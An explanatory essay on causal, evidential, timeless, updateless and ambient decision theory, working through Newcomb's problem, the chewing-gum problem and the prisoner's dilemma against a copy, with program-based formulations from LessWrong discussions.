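# Timeless, updateless and ambient (algorithmic) decision theory: what an agent decides and what follows from it

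## What do causal and evidential decision theory say an agent chooses?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it wants and how likely it thinks each outcome is. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers have argued over two rules for about fifty years. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act with the best expected effects.

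Timeless, updateless and ambient decision theory are newer than EDT and CDT and were developed mostly outside academic philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out timeless decision theory in a long paper the following year. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, also LessWrong contributors, developed ambient decision theory as a variant of Dai's theory. In all three, a decision settles what an abstract program outputs, and whatever follows logically from that output counts as a consequence of the decision. EDT and CDT rest on the more familiar view that a decision is an act somebody performs. That view works well in almost every case, but problems with it in a few odd cases led to the newer theories.

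### Expected utility

EDT and CDT share most of their mathematics. An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. Under both theories, the agent should pick an act with the highest expected utility.

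The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example that shows why the phrase "if the agent performs the act" matters. A student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he had better not study. This reasoning is wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100 for him, that the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

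Nobody disputes that calculation. The dispute is over what "the probability of an outcome if I do this" means when an act is a sign of something that it does not bring about. EDT and CDT use different probabilities at this point:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* is a possible outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes. P(o | a) is ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability that *o* and *a* both happen divided by the probability of *a*. It measures how strongly the agent would expect the outcome if she learned that she had performed the act.

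The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains it with a wet sidewalk. Someone who sees that the sidewalk is wet has reason to think it has rained, but someone who wets it with a bucket does not. Pearl represents the situation as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To calculate the effect of an intervention, one deletes every arrow leading into the variable, sets its value, and recalculates only what lies downstream. Wetting the sidewalk makes it slippery but does not change the probability of rain. A CDT agent treats her own act in the same way, imagining it set from outside while everything it does not cause is held fixed.

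Pearl's graphs are one of several ways to formulate CDT. Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the statement "if I were to do this, that would happen". David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree on any case that meets their background assumptions, and they agree on all the cases below.

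In both formulas, the agent chooses *a*, a single physical act at a particular moment, such as taking one box or two. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on a successor to the timeless theory, an EDT agent asks which physical act would be the best news, while a CDT agent asks which would cause the best outcome. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes the causal procedure as taking the universe as it is at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. Both kinds of agent evaluate their acts given what they have already observed.

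### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two rules lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either Box B alone ("one-boxing") or both Box A and Box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. If it expected her to take only Box B, that box holds $1,000,000; otherwise it is empty. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

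| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility. If an EDT agent learned that she had taken only B, she would be 99% confident that it was full, so she values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, she would be 99% confident that B was empty, so she values two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes only B because one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

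A CDT agent has some credence *p* that box B is full. In her causal graph, her state of mind yesterday influenced both the prediction and today's choice. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow into it and doesn't affect the box, so *p* is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and will almost always have left box B empty.

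The two theories disagree even when the predictor is far less accurate than 99%. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever act the agent chooses. EDT then favours one-boxing when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when *q* is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and concluded that a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the two rules disagree.

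One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that anyone facing the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether the opaque box is full or empty.

### The chewing-gum problem

Newcomb's problem makes EDT look like the better rule to anyone who judges by the money won. The standard case against EDT is a medical one, known as Solomon's problem or, in a version about cigarettes, the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers have trouble setting that aside.

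In the story, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. The cause is a gene, CGTA, which makes its carriers vulnerable to abscesses and also inclines them to chew. The gum itself kills the bacteria responsible. The death rates are:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, but these contradict the table. Whatever share of each group carries the gene, the table implies a rate of at most 89% for chewers and at least 11% for non-chewers. The example works just as well with other figures. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, the death rate among chewers is 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%, and among non-chewers it is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about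 15%.

An EDT agent who takes these overall rates as her own conditional probabilities will refuse the gum, because chewing it would be evidence that she probably has the gene. A CDT agent holds her probability of having the gene fixed while she compares the acts. If she puts it at one half, she has a 48.5% chance of dying if she chews and a 55% chance if she abstains. Whatever probability she assigns, chewing lowers her chance of dying by between 3 and 10 percentage points, so she chews. It is hard to find anyone who thinks she is wrong. Lewis criticized EDT for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

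Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in 1984. If the gene works by giving people a craving for gum, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she carries the gene. Chewing adds no further evidence, so an EDT agent can chew too. Eells extended the argument to agents who cannot observe their own motives by treating a tentative decision as the evidence, but by his own account this extended version of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

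That leaves a puzzle Nozick had raised at the start. In both stories, something already fixed determines whether the agent gets the large prize, and her act is only a sign of it. Anyone who wants to one-box and also chew the gum has to explain how the stories differ. Yudkowsky offers a preliminary explanation that a causal decision theorist can accept. A CDT agent who can bind herself in advance will commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because the commitment causes the million to be there. She has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because no resolution of hers can change her genes. The two problems therefore differ by CDT's own standards, even though the CDT calculation at the moment of choice has the same form in both. This doesn't prove that one-boxing is right once the boxes are on the table.

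### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The same conflict arises without predictors or genes, between two ordinary players who think alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, without communicating. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting.

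Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 behind. Each can therefore be sure of the thousand but cannot influence whether he gets the million. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, and it is more reliable the more alike the two prisoners are.

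In another version of the game, both players are the same deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. They receive the same input, and each knows all of this. A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to the other player's cooperating and holds it fixed when comparing her own moves. Her expected payoff is 2*p* if she cooperates and 2*p* + 1 if she defects, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and each of them gets 1.

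The arithmetic is correct, but two of the four outcomes it includes cannot occur. At *p* = 0.5 the calculation gives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, but the players can actually receive only 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Soares and Fallenstein consider this the central fault of CDT, because the two moves have no causal connection but must logically be the same, and a causal graph cannot represent that constraint. They grant that CDT is right to recommend defection in a related case, where someone can rewrite one of the programs after the copying.

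Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each prisoner who defects is still $1,000 better off than if he had cooperated. An EDT agent who is unsure of her own move cooperates, and her opponent need not be a perfect copy. If the opponent matches her move 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

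### Programs, counterfactuals and proofs

EDT has its own difficulty with deterministic programs. A program's output on a given input is as fixed as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. If an agent knew its own source code and had worked out that it would cooperate, it would give defecting a probability of zero. Calculating P(o | defect) would then require dividing by zero, so the EDT formula would assign no value to defecting. Soares and Fallenstein note that one can add some artificial uncertainty about the act, but this creates a new problem. If the agent would defect only after a cosmic ray had struck its circuits, then conditioning on defection means conditioning on damaged circuits, and the agent does not learn what would happen if it defected with its circuits intact.

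The agent needed a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if it were to do something, whether or not it will. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) bases its account of rational choice on such claims. An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how they differ from conditional probabilities. A sensible person can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we heard that she took the $1, we would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps a collector nearby who pays $1,000 for singles. But if she *were* to take the $1 in the situation as it stands, she would just end up with $99 less than if she took the $100.

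Since a program's output is a mathematical fact, one might hope to settle such questions by proof. A formal proof system consists of axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further sentences, all exact enough for a machine to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system with "2 + 2 = 5" as its only axiom and no rules of inference proves only that one false sentence, so it is consistent but not sound.

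In standard logic, "if" means less than it does in conversation. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, regardless of Q. For a program that in fact cooperates, "if this program defects, it gets a million dollars" and "if this program defects, it gets nothing" are therefore both true.

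## What changes when the choice is a program's output?

In a comment on orthonormal's *Decision Theories* (2012), an introduction to the subject for LessWrong readers, Wei Dai wrote that the timeless, updateless and ambient theories all give new answers to two questions: what an agent decides, and what the consequences of the decision are. In all three, the agent decides the logical fact that the program it consists of gives a certain output. The consequences are whatever follows logically from that fact.

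The output of a deterministic program on a given input is a logical fact, meaning a fact determined by mathematics, and it is the same wherever the program runs. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a single decision therefore determines both moves. Since the players can't move differently, the program only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and it should cooperate.

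The theories differ in how the agent works out what follows from its output. In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent draws a causal graph with a node for the output of its own computation, and intervenes on that node. In updateless decision theory (UDT), it assigns probabilities to possible logical consequences using a "mathematical intuition module", which Dai left unspecified. In ambient decision theory (ADT), it counts only the consequences it can prove.

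### Programs that depend on the agent's output

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached this view by reasoning from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, which records all its memories and sensory input. It has to return an output string, and Dai asked what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of Z.

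Some programs call S as a subroutine, giving it an input and using the result. If a program P calls S on X and receives Y, anyone who knows enough about P's code can trace what P does next and compare it with what P would do after receiving Z. Dai calls the differences the *computational consequences* of returning Y. The prisoner's dilemma between copies fits this description, since one can write the game as a program that calls S twice, once for each player, and then adds up the payoffs.

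Tracing calls misses some effects of S's output. Suppose another program, P′, never calls S but calls S′, a subroutine with different code that always gives the same output as S for the same input. Such equivalents are common. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both return 5,050. Likewise, if S returns Y on input X, then S′ does too, and that output affects what P′ does. Dai calls this wider class of effects *logical consequences*, which include the computational ones.

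Two subroutines can also be related without being equivalent. Dai mentions one that returns only the first bit of S's output. S's choice between the outputs 01 and 10 makes a difference to a program that uses this subroutine, but its choice between 10 and 11 doesn't. Dai also mentions a subroutine that matches S on some inputs and not on others. For example, a predictor might model someone's behavior accurately when she is rested and poorly when she is tired. Her decisions then have consequences for the prediction when she is rested, but may not when she is tired.

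An agent is often unsure which of these relations hold, because no agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. Dai described how to handle this uncertainty as an open problem.

So far the consequences are all facts about abstract programs, but most agents care about the physical world. Dai therefore treats the universe as another program that calls S, or as some other mathematical structure that contains S. An agent's preferences about physical events then become preferences about how that program runs. Dai considered how to translate one into the other faithfully a second open problem. Ordinary causal effects are also logical consequences under this approach. If a robot's program outputs "press the switch" and a lamp comes on, that result follows from the output, the laws of physics and the state of the room. The new theories therefore keep the effects that a CDT agent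 would count and add others, such as the moves of a distant copy.

### Newcomb's problem written as a program

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, used Newcomb's problem to show how easily one can overlook these additional consequences. The starting point is a model by Vladimir Slepnev, in which one program, `agent()`, makes the choice, and another, `world()`, calculates the winnings. The agent program returns 1 for taking only Box B and 2 for taking both boxes. In slightly simplified notation, the world program is:

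```
world():
    box_B = 0 if agent() is 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box_B, plus 1000 if agent() is 2
```

The first line of the calculation represents the predictor, and the second represents the agent's choice. If `agent()` returns 1, the world program returns 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, the world program returns 1,000.

The agent program and the world program are both what Nesov calls constant programs. They take no inputs, so their code alone determines what they return. This makes the problem look odd to anyone used to ordinary optimisation, where a formula contains a control variable, such as the angle at which to throw a stone, and the task is to find its best value. The calls to `agent()` in the world program don't fill that role, because replacing each call with the agent's full code gives one longer program in which no single element is the control variable.

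Nesov's second version makes the danger plainer. The predictor now runs `agent2()`, a different program that returns the same output as `agent()` but need not resemble it in any other way:

```
world2():
    box_B = 0 if agent2() is 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box_B, plus 1000 if agent() is 2
```

Someone who treats the one remaining call to `agent()` as the control variable will hold `agent2()` fixed and get these payoffs:

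| | `agent2()` returns 1 | `agent2()` returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `agent()` returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| `agent()` returns 2 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

This is the usual table for Newcomb's problem, and returning 2 pays 1,000 more in both columns. But the two programs always agree, so the payoffs of 0 and 1,001,000 cannot occur. The agent is choosing between 1,000,000 and 1,000, so it should return 1.

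In the third version, `world3(action)`, the world program takes the agent's action as an explicit input, while the predictor still runs `agent2()`. The problem is the same as before, because the input is whatever `agent()` returns. But `action` now looks like the variable to control, and anyone who varies it alone will conclude that 2 is always better. Nesov substitutes the agent back in, as `world3(agent())`, which makes the world a constant program again. The agent then has to work out from the code everything that depends on its output, rather than rely on a list of dependencies supplied with the problem.

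A commenter called Drahflow asked why the agent could not replace the call to itself with each possible action, run the world program each time, and pick the action with the highest payoff. Nesov pointed to `world2()`. The method works in the original `world()` because the replacement also changes the prediction. In `world2()`, the prediction comes from `agent2()`, which the replacement does not change. If the agent actually takes one box, `agent2()` returns 1, and the test gives two-boxing a payoff of 1,001,000, which the agent cannot get with any output. Nesov added that the line for the agent's own choice could also call an equivalent program. The world program would then never call `agent()`, but its result would still depend on what `agent()` returns.

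The same reasoning separates Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum problem. The predictor ran a program that gives the same output as the agent's, so the content of Box B follows from that output. The process that gave a person her genes did not run her decision program or an equivalent one, so nothing about her genes follows from the program's output. She can therefore take one box and still chew the gum. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes a similar point about the smoking-lesion version, using functional decision theory, the successor to TDT. When only one instance of the decision function matters, choosing the function's output amounts to choosing an action, and the theory agrees with CDT. The paper lists the case where the lesion affects the decision rule itself as a separate problem.

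A predictor's accuracy doesn't show that its predictions depend on the agent in this way. A commenter under orthonormal's introduction imagined a predictor that always predicts two-boxing. If 90% of people take both boxes, this predictor is right 90% of the time. But Box B is empty whatever the agent outputs, so she should take both boxes. Orthonormal accepted the point and changed the wording of the introduction.

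### How an agent can control an output that is already fixed

If the code of `world2()` determines what it returns, it is unclear what the agent has left to decide. Nesov answers that a fact can be determined even when the agent cannot infer it. The agent knows some logical facts and can infer others, but it normally cannot infer its own output before deciding. It can still make a statement such as "`agent()` returns 1" true or false by deciding what to return.

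The agent can learn what would follow from each output before it knows which output it will give. From the code of `world2()`, and the fact that `agent2()` matches `agent()`, it can prove this statement:

*If `agent()` returns 1, then `world2()` returns 1,000,000, and if `agent()` returns 2, then `world2()` returns 1,000.*

Nesov calls this a "moral argument" because proving it justifies an action. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1. Since the "if" part of the first conditional is now true, `world2()` returns 1,000,000. The second conditional is also true, but only because its "if" part is false.

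The result of `world2()` never changes. It was always going to be 1,000,000, because the agent's code was always going to compare the payoffs and return 1. Similarly, a chess program's next move follows from its code and the position on the board, but the program still has to search through the possible moves, and that search makes the move a good one. On this view, deciding is the process that determines the output. If the programmer had left out the comparison, reasoning that the output was fixed anyway, the output might well have been worse.

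This also makes it less strange to say that an agent can control a prediction made yesterday, or the actions of a copy far away. Suppose that an exact copy of you stands in an identical room light-years away and writes on its whiteboard whatever you write on yours. The claim that you can choose what appears on that distant board sounds like magic. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a commentary on a review of decision theories, attributes the oddness to using "you" for a single physical instance of an algorithm that runs in several places. The boards match because the same algorithm runs in both rooms and produces the same output, without any signal passing between them.

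A causal decision theorist can agree that the agent's output and the prediction must match and still take both boxes, because she denies that a rational choice should take account of non-causal connections. Nesov's programs do not settle this dispute, but they show that the new kind of consequence is coherent enough to calculate with, at least in simple cases.

The account also relies on the agent not knowing what it will do. If it could prove in advance that it would not return 2, it could prove any conditional that begins "if `agent()` returns 2". It could prove both that two-boxing leads to 1,000 and that it leads to 2,000, so it could not use these proofs to compare actions. Nesov thought this normally cannot happen, because each possible action appears to lead to one consistent outcome as long as the agent cannot tell which of its conditionals have a false "if" clause.

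That does not tell us what makes 1,000 the *right* payoff for the action the agent never takes. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would hold if a program gave an output that it does not give. Nesov hoped not to need these as a separate ingredient, since the agent can recover the alternatives it needs from the code of the actual world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how learning agents can model one another, describes logical counterfactuals as not yet mathematically well defined and as the most problematic element of functional decision theory. In its own framework, which avoids them, the agent is uncertain about its own policy, treats its choices as evidence about agents that work similarly, and updates by ordinary Bayesian inference.

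### Does the agent have to decide a logical fact?

Nesov objected almost at once to Dai's 2012 summary, arguing in a reply under orthonormal's introduction that calling the decision a "logical" fact does nothing useful. One could instead say that the agent decides a physical event, and then work out what that event implies, including about the decisions of near-copies elsewhere. Even the idea of a program would be unnecessary, because one could specify a location in space and time and find out what is there.

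Dai asked how an agent would represent such a fact. A logical fact can be conveniently written as "the program with source code X outputs Y", and the agent can start deducing from that. To start from a physical event instead, the agent would seem to need built-in knowledge of the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and its own coordinates. Dai thought this less elegant and less practical, and added that the agent would still be deducing logical consequences from the event. Nesov replied that the agent could find its place in the world without knowing how to define that world, as a person can when finding the way home.

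An anonymous commenter tried to say what each side had right. Someone who has a detailed physical model of every instance of a program, and knows that all of them like cake, learns nothing more from "this program likes cake", because the physical and logical descriptions carry the same information. But the commenter saw no physical equivalent for the case where one purely mathematical object controls another. That case matters for UDT because Dai allows an agent to have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically.

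Nesov repeated the objection in *"Logical decision theories"?*, a LessWrong discussion about what to call the whole family of theories. Another contributor replied that Euclid had no formal predicate logic but still drew logical conclusions from his premises. An agent does the same when it asks what follows from the premise that it decides to do something, whatever language it reasons in.

Nesov seems to be right about what the agent decides, and the others about what follows from it. A decision can be identified by its physical location. CDT identifies it this way too, and goes wrong with copies only because it ignores everything except the effects of the physical act. The new theories differ in that they count what the decision implies about every equivalent process. These implications are logical however the decision is described, and programs are a convenient way to write them down.

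### Where the theories and their names came from

Some of these ideas are older than LessWrong. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Douglas Hofstadter introduced "superrationality", the idea that players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same answer and therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists two closer predecessors from 2006. In March, Dai sent an email titled "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure" to a mailing list, and later called it a "proto-UDT". In May, Gary Drescher published *Good and Real*, which defends acting for the sake of outcomes that one's act does not cause.

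The theories were developed over about thirteen months. Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. Within a week, Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which reduces TDT to one instruction: choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you implement, including wherever else it is run or simulated. Drescher proposed a related "meta-circular decision theory" in a comment, and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* presents both approaches. Yudkowsky's longer paper came out in 2010.

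ADT grew out of Dai's theory that same year. Nesov credits Yudkowsky with the idea that a decision can control the world at more points than the agent's actual location, and Dai with the first scheme in which the agent infers those points for itself. Slepnev then wrote an explicit algorithm that could find the proofs it needed to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and later studied its more general properties. In September 2010, Nesov named this kind of control "ambient" because the agent influences its environment wherever facts about its decision have implications, rather than from one particular place.

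Dai recalled in the naming discussion that the name "updateless" came from Yudkowsky. It means that a UDT agent does not explicitly revise its probabilities based on what it observes. "Logical decision theories" eventually stuck as a name for the family, despite Nesov's objection, and LessWrong now uses it for any theory in which an agent decides as though it determined the logical output of its decision algorithm.

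The abbreviation ADT is also confusing because it can stand for either ambient or anthropic decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes the first as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition module with first-order logic, a standard formal language for proofs. An earlier wording in LessWrong's revision history called it "a further development" of UDT. *Anthropic decision theory* is a version of UDT for problems in which agents are unsure which of several possible observers they are.

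Neither Nesov nor the wiki calls the theory "algorithmic". The word would fit, since the agent is an algorithm, but "algorithmic decision theory" is the name of an unrelated academic field that studies computational methods for decision support, including voting, planning and risk analysis. Researchers in that field have held the International Conference on Algorithmic Decision Theory roughly every two years since 2009.

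## How does timeless decision theory work out the consequences?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) uses most of the same methods as CDT, including causal graphs and interventions. But a TDT agent intervenes on a different node than a CDT agent would, a kind of node that ordinary causal graphs don't include.

### Screening off

In Pearl's graphs, each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it and on a background factor, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. The background factors must be independent of one another. If two are related, the graph is missing a common cause and will give wrong probabilities.

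Yudkowsky illustrates this with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelopes must be at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph with no connection between the totals is therefore wrong. The correct graph has a node for the number in the envelopes, with an arrow to each total. Anyone who knows that number learns nothing more about the total on Neptune from the total in Mongolia, so the number is said to *screen off* one total from the other.

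### The two calculators

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replaces the envelopes with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each about to compute 123 × 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of both but have not worked out the answer. If you then see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you will conclude at once that the one on Venus shows it too, before light could travel between them. You can infer this even though you already knew every physical cause the two displays share, which should mean that you learn nothing about one by seeing the other.

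The graph must therefore be missing a common parent of the two displays. The only thing you didn't know was the result of the multiplication, so Yudkowsky adds a node for that result, with an arrow to each display. Such a node is often called a logical node because it represents a mathematical fact that is already fixed.

Yudkowsky's longer paper uses bets to show what goes wrong without the extra node. In its example, the calculators compute 678 × 987, and a reliable source has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each a probability of 50%. If the graph treats the displays as independent, there is a 25% chance that the first calculator shows 669,186 and the second 669,168. A ticket that pays $100 in that event would seem to be worth $25, but no sensible person would pay ten cents for it. The same graph gives a 75% chance that the first calculator shows 669,186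 *or* the second shows 669,168, so you would refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 in that event, even though it is certain to win if the calculators work.

Logical nodes resemble ordinary causes in other ways too. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would infer that the answer was probably 56,088 and that the third had malfunctioned. Nobody observes the node itself, so we learn its value from a physical process, such as a calculator or a calculation on paper. The arrows describe how our uncertainty about the answer is related to our uncertainty about the screens. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product of two numbers physically changes what a screen displays. Someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need these nodes.

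The node must represent a fully specified computation, such as 678 × 987, rather than an algorithm such as "multiply by 987", whose output varies with its input.

### Why the agent's own choice gets a logical node

Yudkowsky's second addition is to have the agent represent its own decision as the output of a computation. He argues for this with the example of Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand games of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is always right. Whenever Bob sees a player take only Box B, he expects it to contain a million dollars, because he knows that the player's earlier state of mind influenced both the prediction and the choice. This causal graph works for all thousand games, but when his own turn comes, Bob deletes the arrow into his act and treats the contents of the box as unrelated to what he does.

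This can cost him money even if he is going to take both boxes anyway. Suppose Box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob takes 63% as his probability that it is full now. He is given a third option of taking both boxes and staking $100 on a bet that returns $500 if Box B is full. He calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he accepts it. The predictor has foreseen that he would take both boxes, so Box B is empty and he loses his stake. Bob can avoid this mistake by predicting his own choice first and lowering his probability to match, but then he needs to know what he will decide before he has finished deciding.

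### The decision rule

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule in one line. In slightly tidier notation, the agent picks the action *A* with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum over outcomes *O* and their utilities works as in the formulas for EDT and CDT, but the rest needs some explanation.

The symbol □→ marks a counterfactual: if the computation yielded *A*, then *O* would happen. The agent evaluates it by surgery, setting the node for its computation's output to *A* and recalculating everything downstream, including every place where the same computation runs and every other computation that depends on its result.

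"Rest of universe" covers the facts the agent takes as given, including the starting state of its computation. A person's genes, education and mood affect her decision by shaping the computation she runs, and they may also affect other things she cares about. Once the starting state is given, it screens off these earlier influences, and only the computation's output from that state remains to be determined. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to free will. Your upbringing can determine that you, rather than a different sort of person, are making a decision, but the decision is still up to you.

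"This computation" refers to the computation that is evaluating the formula. If the program had to run itself to find its output, the second run would have to start a third, and so on forever. Surgery avoids this regress because the program can evaluate its options without first knowing its output. For each possible action *A*, it calculates how good the outcome would be if its output were *A*, then returns the best action.

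The program needs some way to refer to itself. Yudkowsky proposes a "Gödelian diagonal", a technique from mathematical logic for building sentences or programs that contain their own description. Yudkowsky and Soares later explained that this self-reference is harmless, because an agent can have a variable that stands for its own output without knowing the variable's value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

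### Newcomb's problem

To apply the rule to Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky first specifies how the predictor works. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so it is possible to copy him exactly. Experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., put the copy through the choice in an identical setting, and fill Box B only if the copy takes one box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. The main arrows in the graph are:

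```
Andy's state at 7 a.m.        → Andy's act, copy's act
output of Andy's computation  → Andy's act, copy's act
copy's act                    → contents of Box B
Andy's act, contents of Box B → winnings
```

If Andy follows CDT, he sets the node for his own act, which cuts both arrows into it. The copy's act keeps its arrows and its old probabilities, so Box B is equally likely to be full whichever act Andy considers. If he follows TDT, he instead sets the node for the output of his computation. That node determines both acts, and the copy's act determines what is in Box B. Andy therefore compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one.

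As in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the CDT calculation includes mismatched cases that cannot occur. TDT agents also imagine impossible situations, since Andy's computation has only one output and he considers two. Yudkowsky defends this on the grounds that Andy doesn't yet know which of the two outputs is impossible, but can see immediately that the mismatched cases are impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the version with a 99% accurate predictor. In their graph, the output of the agent's decision function has arrows to her act and to the prediction, and a separate node determines whether the predictor makes a mistake. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as under EDT. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that her decision function returns "two boxes", in which case the prediction is probably different too. They argue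 that she therefore has no reason to take both boxes for the extra $1,000, even if she is almost certain that she will take one box and that Box B is full.

She may also doubt whether the predictor is running anything like her computation. Yudkowsky represents this doubt with a node that determines which computation the predictor runs. One-boxing gains her $999,000 if that computation is equivalent to hers and costs her $1,000 if it is unrelated. She should therefore take one box as long as the probability of equivalence is above 0.1%.

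Experiments can't easily decide between the two kinds of surgery, because the theories differ about acts that the agent does not perform. Yudkowsky thinks TDT still has an advantage here. A CDT agent who expects Box B to be empty predicts that one-boxing would get her nothing, but if she tried it "just one time for curiosity", the predictor would have foreseen this and she would find a million dollars. He also gives the causal theorist's reply that in a proper test, some outside force unknown to the predictor would make her take one box, and she would get nothing. Each side is right about its own experiment, but the first changes what the agent's computation returns and the second changes only her physical act, so the choice of experiment depends on the question in dispute.

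### The chewing-gum problem

The chewing-gum problem needs some repair before anyone can draw its graph. In a population of causal decision theorists, everyone who had read the research would chew gum, whether or not they had the gene, so chewing would no longer be evidence of it. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that the gene affects how people make decisions. People without it follow an evidential procedure, E, and avoid gum. Carriers follow a different procedure, X. The graph is:

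```
gene        → act, abscesses
output of E → act (in people without the gene)
output of X → act (in people with the gene)
act         → abscesses
```

There is no arrow from the gene to either output. A gene can affect which computation someone's brain carries out, but it can't affect what that computation returns, any more than it can change the product of 123 and 456.

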